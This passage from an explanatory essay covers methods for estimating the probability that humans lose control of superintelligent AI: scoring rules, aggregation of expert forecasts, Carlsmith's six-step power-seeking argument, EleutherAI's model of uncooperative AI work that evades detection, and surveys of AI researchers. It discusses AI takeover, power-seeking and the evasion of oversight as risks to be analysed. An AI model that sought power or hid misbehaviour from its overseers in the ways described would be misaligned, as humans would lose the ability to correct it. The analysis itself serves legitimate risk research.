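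If the same person says 0.10 in order to sound more alarmed, the expected penalty rises to 0.325 × 0.81 + 0.675 × 0.01 = 0.270. The same holds for any other false answer. If q is what the person believes and r is what they report, the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The person's report does not affect q(1 − q), and (r − q)² is zero only when they report what they believe. In the example, the report differs from the person's belief by 0.225, which adds 0.225², or about 0.051.

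Some other penalties would encourage people to lie. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, someone who believed the probability was 0.325 would expect a penalty of 0.439 for reporting 0.325, but only 0.325 for reporting zero. Even the Brier score can encourage dishonest answers if only the best forecaster wins a prize, because in a large field an extreme answer has a better chance of coming first than a cautious one.

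The score also requires somebody to observe the outcome and apply the penalty. If losing control leaves nobody to do so, the penalty applies only when humans keep control. Its expected value is then q(1 − r)², where q is the probability the forecaster believes and r is the probability they report, and it is smallest when r is 1. A forecaster who believes there is a 32.5 percent chance of keeping control would therefore do best to report 100 percent, since they would get a perfect score if humans keep control and no penalty otherwise.

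People might survive a milder loss of control and still be able to score the forecast. But that could happen decades after the forecast was made, and one outcome would be weak evidence of whether 32.5 percent had been a good estimate.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements when forecasts can't be checked against events. In their main method, reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median answer. If that median is a 40 percent chance of keeping control, a prediction of 38 percent scores better than one of 20 percent, and the organiser can pay the forecasters the same week.

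The incentive to be honest is indirect. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and report what it finds, their best prediction of its answer is their own best estimate. But they could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They would win if they all built serious models and said 500 million, but also if they all did a quick search and said 100 million, or if they all said zero. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they can win only by saying 500 million.

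Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers would soon be known, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices at the end of that month. After exclusions, they had 1,284 participants. One group expected a Brier score based on the outcomes, another expected a score based on how close they came to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group expected no score. On central estimates, the two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. When the researchers also counted the ranges people gave, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the Brier group.

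The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on short-range questions. But it couldn't test a problem that arises with superintelligence: someone who privately sees a 65 percent chance of losing control, but expects the other group's median to be 10 percent, can expect to score best by answering 10 percent. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters have no reason to expect bias from people with strong track records, but nobody has a track record on superintelligence.

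Private knowledge causes a similar problem. A company employee who has seen an alarming test result should ignore it if the other group is unlikely to know about it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Large teams would help with an article in an obscure language but not with a result that a company keeps secret.

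The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Superforecasters scored better than experts on these questions because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar cautions that this may only show that superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

### Asking what a panel will say later

Another way to get a score is to ask what a panel of experts will say later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts whose forecasts the Forecasting Research Institute gathers every month. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI by 2030 writes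 novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

The average expert answered 23 percent for "rapid". The institute's report first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, although the experts had predicted the share of votes that "rapid" would receive. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out the mismatch, and the institute corrected the report after further criticism. The report now says the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid".

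The share of votes a panellist expects does not reveal the probability she assigns to the outcome. Suppose one panellist sees a 5 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't, so the average share she expects is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23 percent. Another panellist sees a 25 percent chance. He also expects 80 percent to choose "rapid" if it happens, but he trusts his colleagues more and expects only 4 percent to choose it by mistake. His average is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 4 = 23 percent. They give the same answer even though he thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as she does.

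Some panellists probably misread the question as well, and at least one superforecaster later said that he had. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress, which might have anchored people.

The institute asked about the panel's votes because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the votes and score the predictions. People could also disagree for years about whether humans still had control over superintelligence. An organiser could ask experts both for their own probability and for what they think the panel will say, then report only their own probabilities as their beliefs and score their predictions about the panel. In a later wave, the institute asked panellists for their timelines for the rapid scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update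 Their AI Timelines*.

### Combining five answers

Suppose five experts give final answers of 1, 5, 20, 50 and 95 percent for the chance of losing control if somebody builds superintelligence. The mean, the sum of the answers divided by five, is 34.2 percent. The running example has a similar figure, but for the chance of keeping control, so by the mean this panel is much more hopeful. The median, the middle answer, is 20 percent.

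A third method takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The five experts' odds are 1/99, 1/19, 1/4, 1 and 19, and their geometric mean is the fifth root of their product. The estimates of 5 and 95 percent cancel, because their odds, 1/19 and 19, multiply to 1. The product is 1/396, and its fifth root is about 0.302. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.302 / 1.302, or 23.2 percent.

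The methods respond differently when one expert becomes more extreme:

| The five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 20, 50 and 95% | 34.2% | 20% | 23.2% |
| 0.001, 5, 20, 50 and 95% | 34.0% | 20% | 7.0% |
| 1, 5, 20, 50 and 99.9% | 35.2% | 20% | 40.0% |

The median doesn't change at all, which is its main advantage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses it to summarise first-round estimates because it limits the effect of outliers. But the median also discards much of the information in the experts' answers. If the two most worried experts lowered their estimates from 50 and 95 percent to 21 and 22, the panel would be far more hopeful, but the median would still be 20.

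The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the five experts is correct but has no idea which. It also suits decisions in which the expected harm is proportional to the probability, because averaging the probabilities gives the same expected harm as calculating it for each expert and averaging the results. But the mean hardly changes if one expert's estimate is 0.001 percent instead of 1 percent, even if that expert had strong evidence for the lower figure.

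The geometric mean of the odds gives weight to such differences. It also gives the same result whether the experts' answers are combined before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose a failed safety test leads all five experts to double their odds of losing control. The geometric mean gives 37.7 percent whether the organiser combines the original answers and then doubles the odds, or combines the experts' revised answers. The ordinary mean gives 51 percent with the first method and 41.8 percent with the second. On large sets of resolved forecasting questions, the geometric mean of the odds has usually been slightly more accurate than the mean or the median.

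Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives overconfident experts a lot of influence. If one expert answers exactly zero, the result is zero, whatever the others say. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean of the probabilities instead, using the example of two experts who give 1 and 10 percent. Their mean is 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2 percent.

The geometric method can also give different results depending on how the organiser divides up the outcomes. Suppose two experts both see a 50 percent chance of keeping control. One gives 49 percent to an AI takeover and 1 percent to a gradual loss of control, and the other gives the reverse. If the organiser combines only their chances of keeping and losing control, the result is a 50 percent chance of keeping it. If the organiser takes the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes and rescales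 them to add up to 100, that chance becomes 78 percent. The arithmetic mean gives 50 percent either way.

Some forecasters move the combined figure further from 50 percent, which they call extremizing. They do this because experts who reach similar conclusions from different evidence have more reason for confidence together than any one of them has alone. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that a small adjustment is more likely to help than to harm when some forecasters know more than others. Raising the example's odds to the power of 1.5 would reduce 23.2 percent to 14.3 percent. The case for extremizing is weak here, because experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers and seen the same test results.

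For most readers the five separate answers are more useful than any combined figure. Hanea and colleagues note that some analysts prefer to give decision-makers a set of estimates when schools of thought produce very different ones. Someone who hears only "34 percent" would probably imagine a moderately worried panel, when one member thinks losing control is very unlikely and another thinks it is almost certain.

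## Building an estimate from separate steps

If one expert puts the probability of losing control at 1 percent and another puts it at 95 percent, they may disagree about only one thing, such as how hard alignment will be. Their final figures don't show what it is, but they can find out by splitting the question into steps and comparing their probabilities for each step.

The steps go in order, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For three steps A, B and C, the chance that all of them happen is

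P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a forecaster thinks humans will keep control of superintelligence only if three conditions hold. Alignment methods must work on it, which she considers 70 percent likely. If they work, she sees an 80 percent chance that every developer uses them. If every developer does, she sees a 60 percent chance that governments keep the power to overrule AI systems instead of gradually giving it up. She therefore puts the chance that humans keep control at 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 34 percent. A colleague who shares her first two estimates but gives governments a 90 percent chance of keeping that power would get about 50 percent, so they disagree only about the governments step.

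### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses six steps to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His estimate concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Such systems could fall well short of superintelligence.

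He estimated a 65 percent chance that building them becomes possible and affordable by 2070. If it does, he put the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80 percent. Most of the other 20 percent covers cases where planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful, perhaps because collections of specialised systems can do the work.

The alignment step is the claim that systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gave this a 40 percent probability. He expected full alignment to be very difficult, but also thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment.

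If the safe kind is much harder to build, he saw a 65 percent chance that deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He gave 40 percent to this growing until practically all humans are permanently disempowered, and 95 percent to that being an existential catastrophe. The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

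or about 5 percent. He would add a point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't follow all six steps, for instance because someone builds the systems out of curiosity without a strong incentive.

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he used low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. As Alex Bates notes in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Carlsmith doesn't seem to have published new numbers for the steps, so readers can't tell which of his beliefs changed.

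Carlsmith's estimate is easier to compare with the running example if we leave out two of his steps. One is the arrival of the systems, which the running example assumes, and the other is whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which is a separate question from whether it happens. Multiplying the remaining four gives 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or about 8 percent. A forecaster who puts the probability that humans lose control at 65 to 70 percent would need to average about 90 percent across those four steps. The disagreement is probably smaller than the gap between these figures, because Carlsmith's systems can be much weaker than superintelligence and his estimate only runs to 2070.

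### Reviewers who used the same steps

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, and most of them gave their own numbers for the same steps. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002 percent (one in five million), from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who merged several of the steps. Others gave 0.4, 3.5, 9, 12 and 30 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave 65 percent.

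The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters the same questions. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, also by Carlsmith, gives their median answers from May 2023.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Original report | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
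| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| It permanently disempowers practically everyone | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the steps | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
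| Overall estimate given | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Everyone in the table thinks these systems will probably be possible by 2070. They disagree most about alignment and about whether humans could recover after a disaster. Kokotajlo expected few useful warnings and a poor response to them, while Thorstad doubted that AI could disempower people permanently.

The superforecasters and Carlsmith gave similar odds of a disaster but disagreed about what would follow it. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the first four steps gives about a 10 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 14 percent. But he thought such a disaster would lead to permanent disempowerment 40 percent of the time, and they thought 5 percent. Evidence about the aftermath, such as how quickly governments could find and shut down copies of a misbehaving system, would therefore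 help settle the disagreement.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he pointed out that superforecasters have less of a track record on long-range questions. He also considered the final step largely an ethical question, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on ethics.

### Splitting the question the other way

A forecaster can also list the ways humans could lose control. Suppose there are four: a system escapes and seizes power, a government puts AI in command during a war and can't take back control, saboteurs release a system without safeguards, and people gradually hand over every important decision. If each has an independent 10 percent chance, the probability that humans avoid all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which leaves about a 34 percent chance of losing control.

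The calculation based on three conditions for keeping control gave a 34 percent chance of keeping it. Both calculations are correct and use moderate-looking numbers, but their forecasts are nearly opposite. The conditions assume that humans lose control unless everything goes right, while the list of routes assumes that they keep it unless something on the list goes wrong. The estimated chance of keeping control will be too low if one of the conditions isn't really necessary, and too high if the list leaves out a route that nobody thought of.

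The forecaster can check for this by treating the failure of each condition as a separate route to losing control. She gave a 30 percent chance that alignment methods fail. The chance that they work but some developer doesn't use them is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percent. The chance that they work and every developer uses them, but governments give up their power, is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 22 percent. These add up to 66 percent. If she would have given each route 10 percent when asked about it separately, her beliefs are inconsistent and she has to decide which numbers to change.

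The total for the four routes also depends on whether they are independent. The chance of losing control is 10 percent if they all have the same cause and always happen together, and 40 percent if no two can happen together.

Soares and another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, thought Carlsmith made the risk look too small by setting out the steps to catastrophe rather than to survival. Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. Lifland would have asked how likely the world is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. That question leads to a higher estimate of the risk, because a world that has avoided disaster so far may not have reached such a state.

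Carlsmith also tried stating his argument in positive form. In a shortened version, he gave a 35 percent chance that the systems don't become possible by 2070. If they do, there is a 65 percent chance that alignment isn't much harder, and if it is much harder, an 80 percent chance that humans still avoid a catastrophic loss of power. Together these give about a 95 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which matches his original 5 percent estimate that it would happen. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, and he was still imagining the same sequence of events. A better test would be to get estimates from someone who hadn't seen the original steps.

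### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people multiply the probabilities of separate steps without fully imagining that the earlier steps have happened. They therefore give the later steps too low a probability, and the final estimate is too low.

For example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and humans lose control only if all three safeguards fail. Each safeguard has a 90 percent chance of failing if alignment is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy, so its overall chance of failing is 50 percent. A forecaster who multiplies the three overall chances gets 12.5 percent, about a third of the true risk, which is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5 percent. One failure is strong evidence that alignment is hard, so the estimated chance of a second should rise to 82 percent, and after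 two failures the chance of a third should rise to 89 percent.

People may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities. If ten steps each have a 99 percent chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 90 percent. Someone who won't go above 90 percent for any step gets at most about 35 percent, and more steps would lower this further.

Both mistakes make the final outcome look less likely. In Carlsmith's report, that outcome is a catastrophe, so the mistakes would make the risk look too small. In the example with three conditions, the outcome is that humans keep control, so the mistakes would make the forecaster too pessimistic.

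Carlsmith accepts that these biases may affect his estimate. He replies that a single direct estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many conditions. He adds that a flaw in one method doesn't show that another is better. When he reduced his argument to three steps, he again got about 5 percent (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20). He didn't think this proved much, because by then he was used to thinking about the argument in six steps.

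Some evidence suggests that multiplying steps produces lower figures than asking for an overall estimate. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians for the separate steps. Bates asked survey respondents directly about the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming somebody invents it, and their answers averaged 23.2 percent. Their average answers to the separate steps multiplied to 18.7 percent. For groups, part of the gap may be arithmetic, because multiplying the group's medians or averages usually gives a different result from multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the median or average.

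This doesn't show that the direct answers are more accurate. A forecaster whose two answers differ can go back through the steps and ask what she would believe about alignment if every earlier step had already gone wrong. If her later numbers rise a lot, she probably made the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

### Uncertainty about each step

Forecasters are also unsure of the number they give for each step. Bates, who has a background in health economics, tried to account for this uncertainty in an entry for a contest on AI forecasts. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a modified version of Carlsmith's steps, which had no deadline and assumed that somebody invents AGI. He added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic.

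Bates then used a computer to generate 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each forecast, the computer picked a respondent's answer at random for each step, then multiplied the six answers. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method to study the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens when so many places seem habitable.

A single low answer keeps the product low, because the other answers can't exceed 100 percent to make up for it. For example, four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent give a product of about 1 percent. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3 percent, though roughly one in 20 were 50 percent or more. Their ordinary mean was around 15 percent. Bates's headline figure of about 1.6 percent is their geometric mean, the 5,000th root of the product of all 5,000 forecasts.

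A simpler case shows why a decision-maker should use the arithmetic mean of the possible risks rather than the geometric mean. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, with a 30 percent chance of losing control, or easy, with a 0.1 percent chance. The arithmetic mean of these two risks is about 15 percent, and the geometric mean is 1.7 percent. In 2,000 such situations, alignment would be hard in about 1,000 and easy in the rest. Humans would lose control in about 300 of the hard cases and one of the easy cases, which is 301 losses in 2,000, or about 15 percent.

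A decision-maker who needs the overall chance of losing control should therefore use the mean. The arguments for combining experts' forecasts with a geometric average don't justify the 1.6 percent figure, because most of the artificial forecasts mix several people's answers and may match nobody's beliefs. Bates says people could dispute whether 1.6 percent gives fair betting odds, and he puts more weight on the spread of the forecasts.

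The mean can mislead in the Fermi paradox because it is the expected number of civilisations, not the probability that any exist. Scott Alexander's example is a coin toss that decides whether there are 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but there is an even chance that humans are alone. In the AI case, each forecast is already a probability, so the mean of the forecasts is the overall probability.

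The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Suppose an expensive treaty is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10 percent. At a mean risk of 15 percent, a government should sign it, but if alignment turns out to be easy, the money will have been wasted. It would be better to find out first whether alignment is hard, if there is time. Bates recommends spending much more on this kind of research.

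The 15 percent may itself be too low. Picking each answer separately assumes that people's answers to different steps are unrelated, and Bates acknowledges that his method doesn't work if the steps are correlated. Suppose half the respondents give 90 percent for each of three steps and the other half give 10 percent. Multiplying each person's own answers gives an average of 36.5 percent, but mixing answers from different people at random gives 12.5 percent. The geometric mean is 2.7 percent either way.

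### Starting from similar cases

Forecasters can also estimate the probability of one step, or of the whole outcome, from how often similar things have happened. Freitas-Groff collects such comparisons as starting points in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The resulting chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparison he uses.

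The lowest figures, none above 0.06 percent, are for known threats to human survival, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons. His estimates of the share of other species that die out when a more capable species arrives are much higher, averaging about 7 percent and going as high as 67 percent.

Based on inventions that people once feared, Freitas-Groff estimates a 0.6 to 6.3 percent chance that the next such invention will cause human extinction. None has done so yet, but the estimates are above zero because they start from a standard assumption about an unknown frequency. Under this assumption, if n threatening inventions have caused no extinction, the chance that the next one will is 0.5/(n + 1). This is 4.5 percent for ten inventions and 0.6 percent for 80, so the estimate depends heavily on which inventions count as threatening.

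He also estimates how much of humanity's present resources AGI might come to control, using comparisons such as the share that governments and companies control. His figures range from 5 to 60 percent and average 16 to 26 percent. These figures are mostly shares of resources, not probabilities. If AI systems controlled a fifth of the world's resources, humans might still be able to correct and replace them, or might already have lost control.

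Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which ones lead to a high or low estimate. In his results, the more weight someone gives to what humans have done to other animals, the higher the estimated risk.

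He suggests treating such a figure as a starting point and adjusting it for more specific arguments. Suppose someone starts at a 20 percent chance of losing control, or odds of 1 to 4. To reach the 65 to 70 percent in the running example, or odds of about 2 to 1, the remaining evidence would have to be about eight times as likely if humans will lose control as if they will keep it. Someone who starts at 4 percent would need evidence about 48 times as likely. Readers can then ask a person with a high estimate which evidence is that strong.

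### A model of AI that builds AI

Some researchers try to rely less on opinion. In a 2025 paper on scalable oversight, which uses weaker systems to supervise stronger ones, one team tried to derive the probability of losing control from experiments. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has instead modelled what happens as AI takes over the work of building new AI. A fixed sequence of steps describes this process poorly, because each generation of systems affects how well people can control the next.

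EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026) divides the work AI systems do on AI development into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct future systems, and uncooperative work makes this harder. Each pool tends to produce more of its own kind. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative systems find and fix bad behaviour, while uncooperative systems find ways to avoid detection.

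Leaving out human labour and some other details, the uncooperative share of new work is

(1 − f)(kc + u)

where c and u are the current cooperative and uncooperative shares, k is the leakage rate and f is the fraction of bad behaviour that gets fixed. Suppose 5 percent of the work is uncooperative and leakage is 6 percent. Before any fixes, the uncooperative share of new work would be 0.06 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 10.7 percent. Fixing 60 percent of it leaves 4.3 percent, so the uncooperative share shrinks. Fixing 40 percent leaves 6.4 percent, so it grows, and would eventually settle at about 8 percent. If people fixed only 20 percent, it would settle at about 19 percent.

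In the full model, the fraction that gets fixed falls as automated work becomes harder to inspect and uncooperative systems get better at hiding. On EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share rises from 5 percent to about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk. About three times as much monitoring would keep the share below 10 percent.

EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and 35 percent of the runs ended well. This figure is a share of model runs and depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose, so it means something different from the similar figure in the running example. The model assumes that companies and governments don't respond to what they see, although a sharp rise in misbehaviour would probably lead them to spend more on safety.

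The results are very sensitive to quantities that nobody has measured well. In *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, the model's creator says he puts little weight on its outputs as predictions. If uncooperative work reproduces itself 3 to 4 percent more effectively than he assumed, the model ends in a complete takeover. On the other hand, the model assumes that all misbehaviour can spread to later systems. If only a tenth of it can, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5 percent instead of 25 percent.

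The model may be more useful for working out how new evidence should change an estimate, which EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* presents as one of its purposes. For example, EleutherAI looked at the point in each run when AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do. If observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's at that point, 60 percent of those runs ended well, compared with 29 percent if it was higher. When AI was contributing five times as much as humans, the figures were 79 and 22 percent.

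## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Several groups have asked AI researchers and forecasters to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI. The medians in the main studies range from 0.38 percent to 25 percent, and much of that variation comes from differences in who answered and what they were asked.

### Four questions about extinction

Researchers have been surveying AI experts about the long-run future since at least 2009. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013 in which four groups of experts expected superintelligence to follow less than 30 years after machines reached a high general level of intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in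 October 2023.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the last two of these rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 almost all respondents answered a question that assumed "high-level machine intelligence" would someday exist, with unaided machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

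Each person was also asked one of three other questions, chosen at random. The general question was how likely future progress in AI was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. The third was the general question with a limit of 100 years.

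| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from inability to control AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

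The mean answer to the general question was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. On the question about long-run outcomes, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good one.

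Of the 671 respondents who answered a question about why people worry about future risks from AI, 55 percent said the concern was due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can consistently believe this and still worry about AI, for example by thinking that the public worries about the wrong things. But the answers to the two questions, taken separately, give very different impressions of the field.

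### Naming the loss of control

The medians in the second and third rows of the table are inconsistent. Extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than the general case, yet its median was higher. The same thing happened in 2022, when Grace (2022) called the result "weirdly more" than the general figure of 5 percent.

Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. A person asked about "AI advances" in general might think of better medicine and translation software, while someone asked about inability to control AI has already been told how a catastrophe could begin.

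The effect is also smaller than it looks from the medians. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when hardly anyone has changed their mind. If 53 people out of 100 answer 5 percent and 47 answer 10 percent, the median is 5 percent, but it doubles if four people move from 5 to 10. In the 2023 survey, 47 percent of people gave at least 10 percent on the general question and 51 percent did on the one about control. Random groups of that size would differ by four points or more about one time in ten even if the wording had no effect. The 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but only 149 and 162 people answered its two versions.

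The 10 percent figure is the probability that humans fail to control AI and that extinction or something comparable follows. It comes from the only one of the four questions that mentions control, but it doesn't measure the probability that humans keep control, because a respondent who expected humans to lose control and live comfortably afterwards could have answered zero.

Another part of the survey suggests that many researchers doubted that AI systems would seek power, which is one of the usual explanations of how humans could lose control. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was at least 50% for every trait except taking actions to attain power.

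Other wording effects in the same survey were much larger. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Answers also depended on whether people estimated the probability for given years or the year for given probabilities. For all tasks, the first group put the 50 percent date 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away.

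Grace and her co-authors cite a more extreme case from a study of college graduates, whose estimates of the existential risk from AI fell by a factor of almost a million when the organisers gave examples of events with very low probabilities. Examples might affect AI researchers less, because they are more used to numbers and to the subject. Grace and her co-authors also found that respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. This is the opposite of what one would expect if high answers came mainly from people unused to small probabilities, but it could equally mean that worried people think about the subject more.

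### From 5 to 10 percent

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Globaia, the median researcher gave catastrophe a 10 percent probability, twice the 2023 figure, on a question that specified no timeframe. If Globaia compared answers to the same question in both years, that question can't be the one about inability to control AI, because the median for that one was already 10 percent in 2023.

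The doubling of the median may reflect a real change in opinion after a year of rapid progress, but a small shift could also explain it. On the general question, 47 percent of researchers had already given a probability of at least 10 percent in 2023, so a few more doing so would be enough to produce the new median. The mean and the share who gave at least 10 percent are better measures of whether researchers became more worried.

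An earlier change shows how much opinion can shift without moving the median. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent, the same as in 2016. But the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. Researchers became less worried about the worst outcomes even as their estimated date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. A change in the sample might explain part of the fall, since AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but authors from the original two gave answers very similar to the others'.

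Surveys by other teams have produced lower figures. Grace and her co-authors mention a 2019 survey in which 524 of the 2,652 researchers invited took part and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In 2022, 36 percent of 327 computational linguists agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A person could agree with that statement and still think such a catastrophe very unlikely.

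### The researchers who didn't reply

In 2023, 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey. If those most worried about AI were also the most likely to answer, the results would overstate the concern among researchers as a whole.

On the general question, 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, but only 15 percent of the people contacted replied. If none of the others would have given such an answer, the true share among everyone contacted would be about 7 percent (0.15 × 47). If all of them would have, it would be 92 percent. Both extremes are implausible, but even if people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to give such an answer, the true share would be 27 percent.

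AI Impacts tried to keep researchers' views on extinction from affecting who answered its survey. It paid participants and kept hints about the subject out of the invitation, so that researchers would decide whether to respond before they knew what the survey was about. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. Only about 10 percent said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than humans, so most respondents don't seem to have been activists. Response rates also tend to be low when the invitation list is long, and about 10 percent is typical for lists of more than 20,000 people.

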